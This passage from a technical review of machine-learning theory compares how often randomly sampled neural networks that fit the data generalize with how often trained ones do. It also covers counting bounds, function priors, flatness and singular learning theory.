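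The walk uses the test labels at every step, so it can measure the space of networks but could not serve as a training method. It is also slow. With 300 or 600 training images, a run took between 11 and 27 days, even though Pakman and colleagues divided the range of test accuracies among several walks, which ran on separate graphics processors and occasionally exchanged networks. They also had to confine each count to a window of test accuracy ten percentage points wide, which they placed by trial and error.

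*Density of states in neural networks* (2024) had already used the algorithm on networks, but counted them only by training error, which does not measure how well they generalize.

### High-volume networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion to Peleg and Hein. They estimated *entropy*, their term for the logarithm of volume, for every combination of training loss and test performance. They used a Wang–Landau random walk for the smallest networks. For the others, they treated the weights as the positions of atoms and simulated their motion, which moves all the weights at once.

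At each training loss, they compared the networks that fill the most volume with networks that SGD had brought to the same loss:

| Task | Training examples | Weights | High-volume networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | Generally better |
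| Electronic band gaps of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

In the polymer task, a pretrained language model supplied the inputs to a small network, and only the small network varied. High-volume solutions also had a strong advantage when a ResNet with 43,604 weights was fitted to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images.

As expected, at high training losses the networks with the most volume did no better than random guessing, scoring 50% on the spirals and 10% on MNIST. Their accuracy rose steeply only at low training losses. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had found the same kind of advantage over networks trained with Adam on the full training set.

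The advantage of high-volume networks over trained ones shrank as the networks became wider. In a version of the spiral task with 250 training points and a numerical output, Yang and colleagues increased the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units. At 1,000 units, when the networks had more than a million weights, the high-volume networks were no longer better than the trained ones. The trend was similar in the other three tasks. Yang and colleagues relate it to the behaviour of infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues also used wide layers when they found a close match between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

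The apparent advantage of random networks depends on the optimizer. In the experiment on width, Yang and colleagues trained with Adam because SGD did much worse. A poor optimizer makes random networks look better by comparison, as it did for Chiang et al., so part of their advantage among narrow networks may reflect how badly gradient methods train such networks. Even so, training would still have failed to select networks by volume. Yang and colleagues suggest building optimizers that search for high-volume networks.

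### More data and a smaller gap

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, and Pakman and colleagues describe the experiments of Yang and colleagues as belonging to a "high sample regime". They therefore counted networks at three sizes in between, with all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their base model has 75,958 weights. For comparison, they trained the same networks by a gradient method designed for binary weights, both with small batches (SGD) and with the full training set at every step. On MNIST, the base model had these test accuracies:

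| Training images | Random | SGD | Full batch | SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% | 6.7 points |

Trained networks' lead over random ones also shrank between 30 and 300 images for both training methods, both datasets and two other architectures, one deeper and one wider. But between 300 and 600 images, the lead grew in four of the twelve comparisons. With more data, random networks that fit the data became more accurate on the test set, and the range of their accuracies narrowed steadily.

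Gradient descent's lead in percentage points would be expected to shrink somewhat as both accuracies rise towards 100%, so it helps to compare errors as well. On MNIST with 30 images, the random base model made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained on full batches. This ratio rose to 2.0 with 300 images and 2.2 with 600. For the other two architectures, the ratio also ended higher than it began on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. It is therefore too early to conclude that random networks would catch up with enough data. With 600 images, they still trailed in every comparison, by between 5.4 and 13.5 points, and on MNIST the random base model with 600 images did worse than either trained version with 300.

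Full-batch training beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the noise from small batches does not explain why gradient training does better than random sampling in these networks.

### What dataset size leaves unexplained

Training set size cannot explain the whole disagreement, because some of the conflicting experiments used training sets of similar size. Yang and colleagues used 40 points for the spirals, and Peleg and Hein used 32 images. Coverage could explain that conflict, since 40 points cover a plane far better than 32 images cover the possible images. It does not explain the conflict on MNIST, where the high-volume networks of Yang and colleagues beat SGD with 250 training images, while the random networks of Pakman and colleagues lost to gradient training by 6.5 to 16.6 points with 300.

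Network size is a better candidate explanation. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, about 200 times fewer than Pakman and colleagues' base model. Yang and colleagues found that widening a network helps training relative to random sampling, as did Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues' results partly agree. SGD's lead was larger in the wider model in five of six cases, but in only three with full batches. In most of their experiments, random networks also improved slightly with width, whereas Peleg and Hein's did not. Depth had mixed effects.

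The experiments also use different definitions of fitting the data. Guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors, even if it barely gets the labels right. Pakman and colleagues count networks the same way. Yang and colleagues consider training losses down to about 0.02, where a network typically gives the correct label a probability of about 98%. Chiang and colleagues found that, among guessed networks with perfect training accuracy, those with lower normalized losses predict better. A random low-loss network may therefore predict much better than one drawn from the larger set of networks that make no training errors.

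Large weights alone can give a classifier a low loss, which complicates this explanation. Two classifiers with equal losses can therefore have very different distances between the training examples and the class boundary. The house-price and polymer tasks avoid this problem because the network predicts a number, and enlarging its weights would usually worsen the fit. The high-volume networks did better than SGD-trained networks on house prices but hardly better on polymers.

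Binary weights also limit how far these results can be reconciled. They simplify the counting, because every setting has the same norm and the number of settings is finite, but they also remove the differences in scale that strongly affected SGD in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model modern training. They have shown that the typical network that fits the data improves quickly as the training set grows, and that small training sets exaggerate gradient descent's advantage when it is measured in percentage points. Settling the conflict would require varying the data, the width and the required loss separately in the same networks with continuous weights.

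### Why a typical solution can be poor

*Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (2020) reported that the great majority of classifiers that fit their data have a very small test error relative to the worst case, and that the errors concentrate around one value as models grow. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) prove that, for linear classifiers with few examples per dimension, all but an exponentially small fraction of those that fit the data have nearly the same test error. But gradient descent has a lower test error than this typical value, so the solutions it finds are extremely rare among those that fit.

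Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, drawn from two Gaussian clouds whose centres each lie two standard deviations from their midpoint. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3%. Chen and El Alaoui's formulas give an error of about 49%, barely better than guessing, for a random classifier that fits all 100 examples. The maximum-margin classifier, to which gradient descent converges under logistic loss, has an error of about 35%. The examples constrain only 100 directions, so the random classifier keeps random weights in the other 9,900, and these affect its predictions much more than the weights the data constrain. Gradient descent also starts with random weights, but under logistic loss it keeps enlarging the weights along the directions of the examples until the starting weights no longer matter.

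Chen and El Alaoui trace the more optimistic conclusion of 2020 to the assumption that the classes move further apart as the number of dimensions grows. If the separation stays fixed, good solutions are rare. The typical classifier improves when the classes are further apart or there are more examples per dimension. Pakman and colleagues found a trend in the same direction in binary networks.

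## Theorems on random networks that fit the data

A random classifier that fits all the examples can be barely better than guessing if there are few of them, but it must predict well once there are enough. Several theorems give an upper limit on how many are needed. The limit depends on the *target*, the function that gives the correct labels, and on how likely a random draw from the prior is to compute it.

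### Choosing from 1/p networks

Suppose each draw from the prior computes the target with probability p. Guess and check then finds the target after about 1/p draws on average. Because the target fits any correctly labelled training set, the search stops there if it has not stopped already. The draws do not depend on the data, so guess and check picks from a list of about 1/p networks that one could write down before seeing any examples.

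A network with an error of ε or more on new examples fits N independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than exp(−εN). The chance that any such network on the list fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−εN)/p. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most about

[log(1/p) + log(1/δ)] / N.

If p is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, log(1/p) is 230, and with δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) adds 3. An error of 5% then requires 233/0.05, or roughly 4,700, examples. Nobody could run guess and check for 10¹⁰⁰ draws, but the result still describes the typical network that fits the data.

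The argument has a gap, because the number of draws is random and depends on the training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) address this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* by showing that the target almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 1/p draws. The multiple enters only through its logarithm and raises the requirement in the example to about 4,830. Pakman and colleagues also credit a 2024 paper by Berchenko with the same reasoning.

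Comparing volumes avoids the unresolved issue. Averaged over training sets, the networks that fit the data but have error at least ε occupy at most exp(−εN) of the prior volume. Together, all the networks that fit the data occupy at least p of that volume, because those that compute the target always fit. The chance of drawing a network with error at least ε from those that fit is therefore at most exp(−εN)/p, the same bound as before.

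This result states the volume hypothesis as a theorem, and p determines whether it applies. With p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10,000 examples, a corollary in Buzaglo and colleagues implies that networks with an error of 5% or more make up less than 10⁻¹⁹ of the fitting volume, for all but a similarly tiny share of training sets. A training method that generalizes badly would have to be strongly biased towards that small fraction, as the training of poisoned networks is.

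### Why p can be large

Even in a large network with a vast number of possible weight settings, p need not be negligible. Buzaglo and colleagues explain why with an example about computer programs. Suppose a program is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first "END". If a function has a 20-bit program that finishes with "END", the other 980 bits can take any values, so about one string in a million computes it. A function that needs all 1,000 bits has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the rules banned the ignored bits and made all valid programs equally likely, the short program would be no more likely than a long one.

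In a neural network, units that have no effect on the output correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, and each of its 101,000 weights can take one of four values, including zero. If a network with only ten hidden units computes the target, we can embed it in the large network by copying its 1,010 weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 990 units to zero. This fixes 2,000 weights. The remaining 99,000 can take any of the four values, so at least 4^99,000 settings compute the target, and p is at least 4⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

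Then log(1/p) is at most 2,773, so about 55,500 examples, fewer than the number of weights in the network, are enough for an error of 5%. A bound that counts every weight setting as a separate hypothesis would require 2.8 million examples.

Every weight setting has the same prior probability here, so looking for the most probable one would be useless. The target's advantage comes entirely from the number of settings that compute it.

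In deeper networks, the saving depends on the design. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. Embedding a target with ten units per layer fixes about 10,000 of these, the ones that lead into the copied units. If each unit has an adjustable scale factor, as in networks with batch normalization, setting the factor and the bias to zero switches the unit off, so only about 2,100 numbers have to be fixed. In both designs, the count of fixed numbers grows with the width of the large network, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that widening a network improves random solutions.

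The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise, that the weights are discrete and uniformly distributed, and that some narrow network of the same depth computes the target exactly. The last assumption is the most doubtful for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small this target network would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. To match ResNet18, which has an error of about 30%, it could have at most 241,000 weights of two bits each. It would also have to label every photograph correctly, and they note that no network had done this even on MNIST.

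They also extended the result to two-layer networks with continuous weights, provided the training examples keep a minimum angle from the boundaries at which the target's hidden units switch. For Gaussian data, the angles were so small that the bound was no better than the discrete one.

### Memorizing wrong labels

If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits every label cannot compute the target. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) handles this case by replacing the target in the argument with a larger network. One part of this network computes the correct labels, another memorizes which training labels are wrong, and two final layers reverse the answer for those examples.

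If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, specifying which ones takes about N·H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

At η = 0.1, H(η) is 0.47 bits per example. The difficult step in the proof is building the second part from only slightly more than N·H(η) one-bit weights. The fitting volume is then roughly 2^(−N·H(η)), so it shrinks as the training set grows.

The comparison of volumes still works when labels are noisy. A network that disagrees with a fraction e of new noisy labels fits all N training labels with probability (1 − e)^N. Such networks become a negligible share of the fitting volume if 1 − e is less than 2^(−H(η)), where η is the noise rate and H is the binary entropy. For 10% noise, this means an error above 28%. Harel and colleagues prove this limit even when the noise depends on the input. If the noise is independent of the input, they prove that the expected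 error approaches 2η(1 − η), which is 18% for 10% noise, while the best possible predictor has an error of 10%.

An 18% error rate on noisy labels corresponds to a 10% error rate on the correct labels. The random network is therefore wrong on new examples as often as its training labels were. This is far better than guessing, but the network does not average the noise away. The smallest network that fits the data has the same error rate in the limit. Researchers call this intermediate outcome *tempered overfitting*.

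The conditions are far from those in practice. The inputs and weights are binary, and for N examples the network needs at least 16 layers, each wider than about N^(3/4) units. For 50,000 examples, that is more than 3,000 units per layer and about as many units in total as examples. The guarantee requires far fewer units than examples, so it is vacuous at this scale.

### Targets that make errors

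*The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2025) connects the counting argument to PAC-Bayes bounds. When the posterior is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, the KL term is at most log(1/p), so the usual PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average error of these networks. Dziugaite and Roy also give a short proof of a version that bounds the error of a single randomly drawn network.

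They also drop the requirement of a perfect fit and sample weights with probability proportional to the prior times exp(−β × training error), for some constant β. The error of a sampled network is at most that of any smaller network, plus a penalty for the smaller network's size. A larger comparison network may make fewer errors but has a larger penalty.

This suggests measuring the complexity of data by C(ε), the size of the smallest network with an error of at most ε. In slides for a talk on the paper, Dziugaite and Roy write the bound as the minimum over ε of

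ε + O(√(ε·C(ε)/N)).

If C(ε) grows as ε^(−a), the error falls at least as fast as N^(−1/(a+1)). For example, if halving the error always takes a network four times as large, a is 2, and eight times as much data halves the bound. They also argue that if measured errors fall more slowly than this, C(ε) must grow faster than ε^(−a), so they treat the slow improvement of real networks as evidence that standard benchmarks are complex. This inference requires that trained networks do at least as well as sampled ones, because otherwise the training might be causing the slow improvement.

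One can compute the bound with a small comparison network. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Dziugaite and Roy find one by pruning larger networks, and their slides report non-vacuous bounds for MNIST.

### Continuous weights need a stable target

When weights are continuous, the exact copies of a small network have zero volume. For the volume to be positive, each copied weight must be able to vary over an interval, and the function must be preserved when all of them vary at once. Madhow and Wang found a condition under which this holds for ReLU networks of any depth with weights between −M and M.

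The condition, called *structured stability*, requires the activations of the small network to stay below some bound H for every possible input. If every weight moves by at most ρ, the outputs may change by at most Lρ, for any ρ below 1/C. The constants H, L and C describe how fragile the network is, and smaller values allow wider intervals.

Madhow and Wang embed a target network of width w and depth d in a network of width W and depth D. They first pad the target to depth D with layers that pass its values along. They then give the unused units strongly negative biases, so that they always output zero and the weights leading out of them can take any value. About wWD of the large network's roughly W²D weights lead out of the copied units, and these must stay within narrow intervals.

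Restricting a weight to an interval of width ρ reduces the volume by a factor of 2M/ρ, and so adds log(2M/ρ) to log(1/p). In a general network, each layer can amplify the disturbance from the layer before, so ρ may have to shrink exponentially with d, and its logarithm contributes a factor of d. The padding adds no such factor. If the small network matches the target to within τ/2, the probability that a random fitting network misses a new value by more than τ is of order

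wdWD/N,

up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

Structured stability is a form of flatness, and sensitive weights incur the same penalty here as in the description-length argument. However, only the small network that explains the data has to be flat, and training never needs to find that network. Some deep networks are much more stable than the general case. Madhow and Wang construct narrow networks for functions that can be represented as an average over infinitely many ReLU units. The fragility of these networks grows only in proportion to their depth, which reduces the factor of d to a logarithm.

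The numbers remain large. Suppose w = 10, d = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 20, with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.01. About 200,000 weights are restricted, and the general bound allows 121 nats for each. Even if the constant were 1, the guarantee would be vacuous with fewer than 24 million examples, which is more than the number of weights in the network.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training values by a bounded amount. Their proof adds units that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted example, and the error becomes of order W(wD + m)d/N. If the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the values, the bound contains that fraction multiplied by W. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is vacuous unless fewer than one value in a thousand is corrupted. Harel and colleagues' bound has no such factor, but it applies to networks with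 binary weights.

### When width hurts and depth helps

These theorems all give upper limits on the error of random networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random networks do no better than chance in one setting, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The network represents the matrix as a product of d weight matrices of inner width k, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. The test measurements are all perpendicular to every training measurement.

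As the width k grows, each entry of the product of the weight matrices is a sum of more random terms, so by the central limit theorem the entries approach independent Gaussians. In a matrix of independent Gaussians, perpendicular measurements are statistically independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about the test measurements. The probability that a random network that fits the data generalizes therefore converges to the probability for a network drawn without regard to the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

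Gradient descent from small starting weights avoids this problem. For two-layer linear networks, an earlier theorem guarantees that it recovers a low-rank matrix at any width, given suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues say theirs is the first proof of a case where guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product comes close to rank 1. If the unknown matrix also has rank 1, this bias favors the correct answer. A 5-by-5 matrix has 25 entries, but one of rank 1 has only nine free numbers, so 15 suitable measurements can determine it. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth.

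In their experiments with such matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted. The same happened with leaky ReLU units, which neither theorem covers. The width theorem requires an antisymmetric activation function, such as tanh, and a training-loss threshold that stays fixed as the network widens. Guess and check might still work with a stricter threshold at each width. The depth theorem requires a linear network, a target of rank 1 and norm 1, and weights rescaled so that their product also has norm 1.

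The result on width is compatible with the counting argument because the training sets are too small for the counting bound to apply. Suppose all 25 entries of the unknown matrix are 0.2, and each random weight has a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. A very wide two-layer product then matches every entry to within 0.1 with a probability p of about 10⁻²⁰, so log(1/p) is about 46. The bound is vacuous with fewer than 46 examples, but 25 independent measurements determine the whole matrix. In the wide limit, p is also the same for every matrix that is equally far from zero, whatever its rank, so the prior no longer favours simple targets.

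The result on depth is also consistent with the bounds that grow with D, because an upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself falls. Whether depth helps depends on the target. Peleg and Hein found that depth made image classifiers found by guessing worse, and there is no reason to think that their targets resembled a rank-1 matrix.

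## Whether volume or simplicity explains generalization

In the theorems on random networks, targets that a small network can compute have the advantage because they fill a large share of weight space. This suggests that simplicity explains generalization and that large volume is a by-product. Alternatively, the shape of the loss around the trained weights may itself affect generalization. ReLU networks help to distinguish these explanations, since one can change the shape without changing the function the network computes.

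### One function with many curvatures

In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves every prediction the same. Dinh and colleagues show that this divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α makes the largest curvature exceed any given limit. For example, if each layer has one weight, a and b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the function is the same.

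This rescaling also changes the plain volume of a small region by a factor of α^(n₁−n₂), and the determinant formula gives the same factor as long as no curvature is zero. The volume stays the same only if the two layers have the same number of weights (n₁ = n₂).

A prior solves the problem if we treat the rescaling as a change of units and convert the prior to the new units too. Every region then keeps its probability, and every KL divergence keeps its value. Dinh and colleagues trace the confusion to the fact that the Bayesian arguments for flat minima rely on KL divergence, which does not depend on the units, while flatness does.

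If the prior stays fixed while the network moves, however, the prior volume around the network changes. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, the density at a = 10 and b = 0.1 is about 10²¹ times lower than at a = b = 1. To get a number that belongs to the function, one has to add up all its copies:

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. This *function prior* is the probability that random weights compute f, so it does not matter which copy training found. In practice, a "function" here means the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed, finite set of inputs.

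Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, propose replacing flatness with log P(f). They note that others have tried to repair flatness by multiplying each layer's curvatures by the layer's squared norm. This corrects for rescaling whole layers, but not for rescaling the weights of a single unit.

They also rescaled a network in the middle of training. After 140 passes through the data, it classified all 500 MNIST images correctly. Over the next 499 passes, its sharpness fell as it became more confident, while log P(f) stayed constant because its predicted labels no longer changed. They then rescaled two layers with α = 5.9. The sharpness jumped, but log P(f) did not change at first. The steep gradients then briefly pushed the network off the solutions that fit the data, but it soon returned to nearly the same function and a more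 typical sharpness.

### Random weights favour simple functions

P(f) can explain generalization only if it is larger for the functions that real-world problems require. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, measured P(f) for a network small enough to sample directly. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions.

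Some functions appeared repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), a formula with no adjustable constants. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can show only about ten of those orders.

Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string keeps repeating earlier parts of itself. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

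They expected this from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b depend only on the map. The bound keeps complex functions from being common, but simple functions can still be rare. It does not prove that a given map is biased at all.

The bias toward simple functions has to be exponential to be useful, because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity. If there are about 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits and each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. With a much weaker bias, nearly all random networks would compute complex functions.

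In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied how far this bias depends on the type of network. According to Pakman and colleagues, the study found that probability falls roughly exponentially with complexity, and that pushing networks towards chaotic behaviour weakens the bias and harms generalization. In a chaotic network, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can produce unrelated outputs. Pushing networks towards chaos gives better evidence than a correlation because it changes the bias itself, though it may also affect training.

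For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The probability of a labelling, estimated from the infinitely wide version of the network, fell as more of the images lay close to a boundary between labels. They also used the function prior in a PAC-Bayes bound, where the KL term is the negative log of the total prior probability of the functions that fit the data. The networks learned from 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two:

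| Data | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bound of 0.134 implies that a network with random weights labels all 10,000 MNIST images correctly with a probability of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, compared with 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for coin flips. For CIFAR-10, the bounds are close to 0.5, the error of guessing, so they guarantee almost nothing. All six bounds also assume that SGD finds each function that fits the data with a probability roughly proportional to P(f).

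Volume alone does not explain why the Boolean network generalized. The network did worse on unseen inputs as the target became more complex, and it did not generalize on random targets. Each function's volume was the same in all these tests. The difference was whether the target was one of the functions with large volumes.

### The function prior against flatness

Flatness and P(f) are often correlated. Zhang, Reid and colleagues estimated P(f) in the same Boolean system from 100 million random networks and compared it with flatness for the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often. Functions with a larger P(f) had flatter minima.

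To test whether sharpness or P(f) better predicts generalization, they trained networks on data poisoned with wrongly labelled extra images, ranging in number from none to as many as the real training images. They trained a small fully connected network to sort 500 MNIST images into two groups of digits. They also trained a network of the same design and a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, to tell cars from cats in 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured sharpness as the highest loss within a small box around the weights, and estimated P(f) from infinitely wide networks.

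As the amount of poisoned data increased, log P(f) fell closely in line with test accuracy. Flatness tracked accuracy much more loosely. When the small network was trained with Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, flatness no longer tracked accuracy, but the relation between log P(f) and accuracy hardly changed. Switching to Adam weakened the relation between flatness and accuracy less for the ResNet-50.

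This is strong evidence against sharpness as a general predictor. The success of log P(f) is less impressive than it looks, because the "function" includes the network's labels for the test images. By the chain rule,

log P(f) = log P(training labels) + log P(the network's test labels | training labels).

All the networks fit the same training labels, so the first term is the same for each. The second is the probability that an infinitely wide network, after learning the training set, would give the same test labels. If the wide network generalizes well, any network that makes more errors will differ from it more often. Suppose the wide network assigns 95% probability to each of its labels, independently across images. Each differing label then lowers log P(f) by log 19, or 2.9 nats, so log P(f) falls linearly with the number of differing labels. Another accurate classifier could produce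 much the same correlation. The experiment therefore confirms that the wide network's prior suits these images but doesn't explain why. Zhang, Reid and colleagues say that the correlation still needs a proper theoretical basis.

Their comparison is between the total volume of the parameter settings that implement a function and the curvature at one of those settings. Since P(f) is itself a volume, the comparison also does not test simplicity against volume.

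### Sharper networks that generalize better

Fan and colleagues compared flatness in an unusual setting, across networks trained on different amounts of data. In their MNIST experiment, they measured every network's region on the same 60 images. Networks trained on only those images had larger regions but much lower accuracy than networks trained on all 60,000. Across the sizes in between, regions also shrank and predictions improved as the training set grew. CIFAR-10 gave the same result, with 50 images in the smallest training set.

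Radial estimates of volume can be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but the conclusion about flatness does not depend on these estimates. On MNIST, random steps from the networks trained on 60 images went further before the loss reached the threshold, and this held for the shortest, average and longest distances.

When Fan and colleagues measured a network's region on more images, it usually shrank, and it often vanished once those images included some the network had not trained on. Among the networks measured on 600 images, the one trained on those 600 had the largest region. Ordinary training thus found the largest of the measured regions at every dataset size, but more data changed which one was largest. A region's volume rarely grew with more data, but it did in one contrived case, when they expanded a balanced set into one where some classes were much more common than others.

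They also measured each network on its own full training set. In the image tasks, the longest distance to the edge of the region shrank roughly as D^(−s), where D is the number of training examples:

| Network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 0.18 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 88.2% | 0.37 |
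| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 0.23 |

For the fully connected MNIST network, a thousand times as much data reduces the distance to 28% of what it was. The network has 235,000 weights, each adding a dimension, so the estimated volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends on the method. It rose to 0.26 when Fan and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and fell to 0.09 when they stopped scaling the random steps to the size of the weights. Convolutional networks, which suit images better, had lower exponents. Fan and colleagues suggest that these networks' loss on a small dataset already resembles their loss on a large one, so new data change it less.

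There was no power law for the swiss roll or for arithmetic modulo 97, where ordinary training also did not always find the largest region.

These results refute the rule that when two networks fit the same data, the flatter one predicts better. They do not refute a weaker rule, which applies only to networks that differ in how they were trained on the same examples. Smaller batches led to larger regions and better accuracy on MNIST. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, also led to larger regions, but it raised accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the data. The relation between region size and accuracy was noisy among networks that differed only in their random seeds.

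A preference for simple functions can fail in the same way, so the experiment does not favour simplicity over volume. Any two points on a parabola also lie on a straight line. Someone who has seen only those two points should prefer the line, and will predict worse than someone who has seen fifty and can tell that they curve. Similarly, the function that best separates 60,000 digits may well be more complex than the simplest one that separates 60. Fan and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the functions in these experiments.

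Grokking separates simplicity from flatness more clearly. The region around the network shrank as it learned modular arithmetic. Yet the final network uses the cyclic structure of the problem, and Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments in which complexity fell during grokking. So the solution that generalizes is simple but sharp, although solutions of its kind may together have more volume.

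### Whether volume can be an explanation at all

Pakman and colleagues object that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation for explaining generalization. Whether a solution generalizes depends on data outside the training set, so the claim that good solutions have more volume also depends on that data. They think large volume results from the network's bias towards simple functions, and they consider that bias well defined without reference to the test data.

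Suppose the Boolean network learns the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to fill in the rest, and any of them could be correct. Which one is correct determines which solutions are good, but it doesn't change their volumes. Averaged equally over all these possibilities, every learning method gets half of the unseen inputs right. A claim that good solutions have more volume must therefore rely on something about the actual function being learned.

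One can reply that the volume hypothesis is an empirical claim about particular networks and tasks, so unlike a tautology, it can be false. Peleg and Hein's random networks made far more errors than those trained by SGD, and Chen and El Alaoui proved that most solutions are poor for linear classifiers with few examples per dimension. The hypothesis is also well defined once one fixes the distribution of new examples, as Pakman and colleagues do in their experiments.

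Explaining generalization by simplicity instead of volume raises the same difficulty. A network's bias towards simple functions is well defined only once we choose a measure of complexity, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world. The bias helps only if the target is simple by that measure, which again depends on the world. Moreover, a bias towards simple functions means that those functions have more prior volume. The objection therefore counts against volume as a complete explanation, but not as a step in one, because simple targets have large volumes and a learner that favours functions roughly in proportion to their volume finds them.

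### Whether degenerate solutions are simple

Singular learning theory faces a similar objection, since it predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour solutions with a low learning coefficient λ, but not that these solutions suit the real world. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the comparison between SGD and Bayesian sampling, made this argument on a research forum (Skalse, 2023, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*) with the following model:

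f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The only training example is f(1) = 1. The constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest solution, but it requires a product of five weights to equal 1. For f(x) = x⁴, only θ₁ has to equal 1, and the other products can be zero in many ways. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest λ, so the theory's own assumptions imply a learner biased toward the more complicated function.

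The example is weaker than that, because the advantage of x⁴ over the constant grows only as a power of a logarithm. If each function in turn is the truth, both have λ = 5/2, since a product contributes ½ whether it has to equal 0 or 1. They differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The one-weight model f(x) = (1 − a²)x⁴ is a better example. Its loss near x⁴ rises as a⁴, which gives λ = ¼, while the zero function requires a = ±1 and has λ = ½. A low λ can thus go with the more complicated function, depending on how the weights enter the formula.

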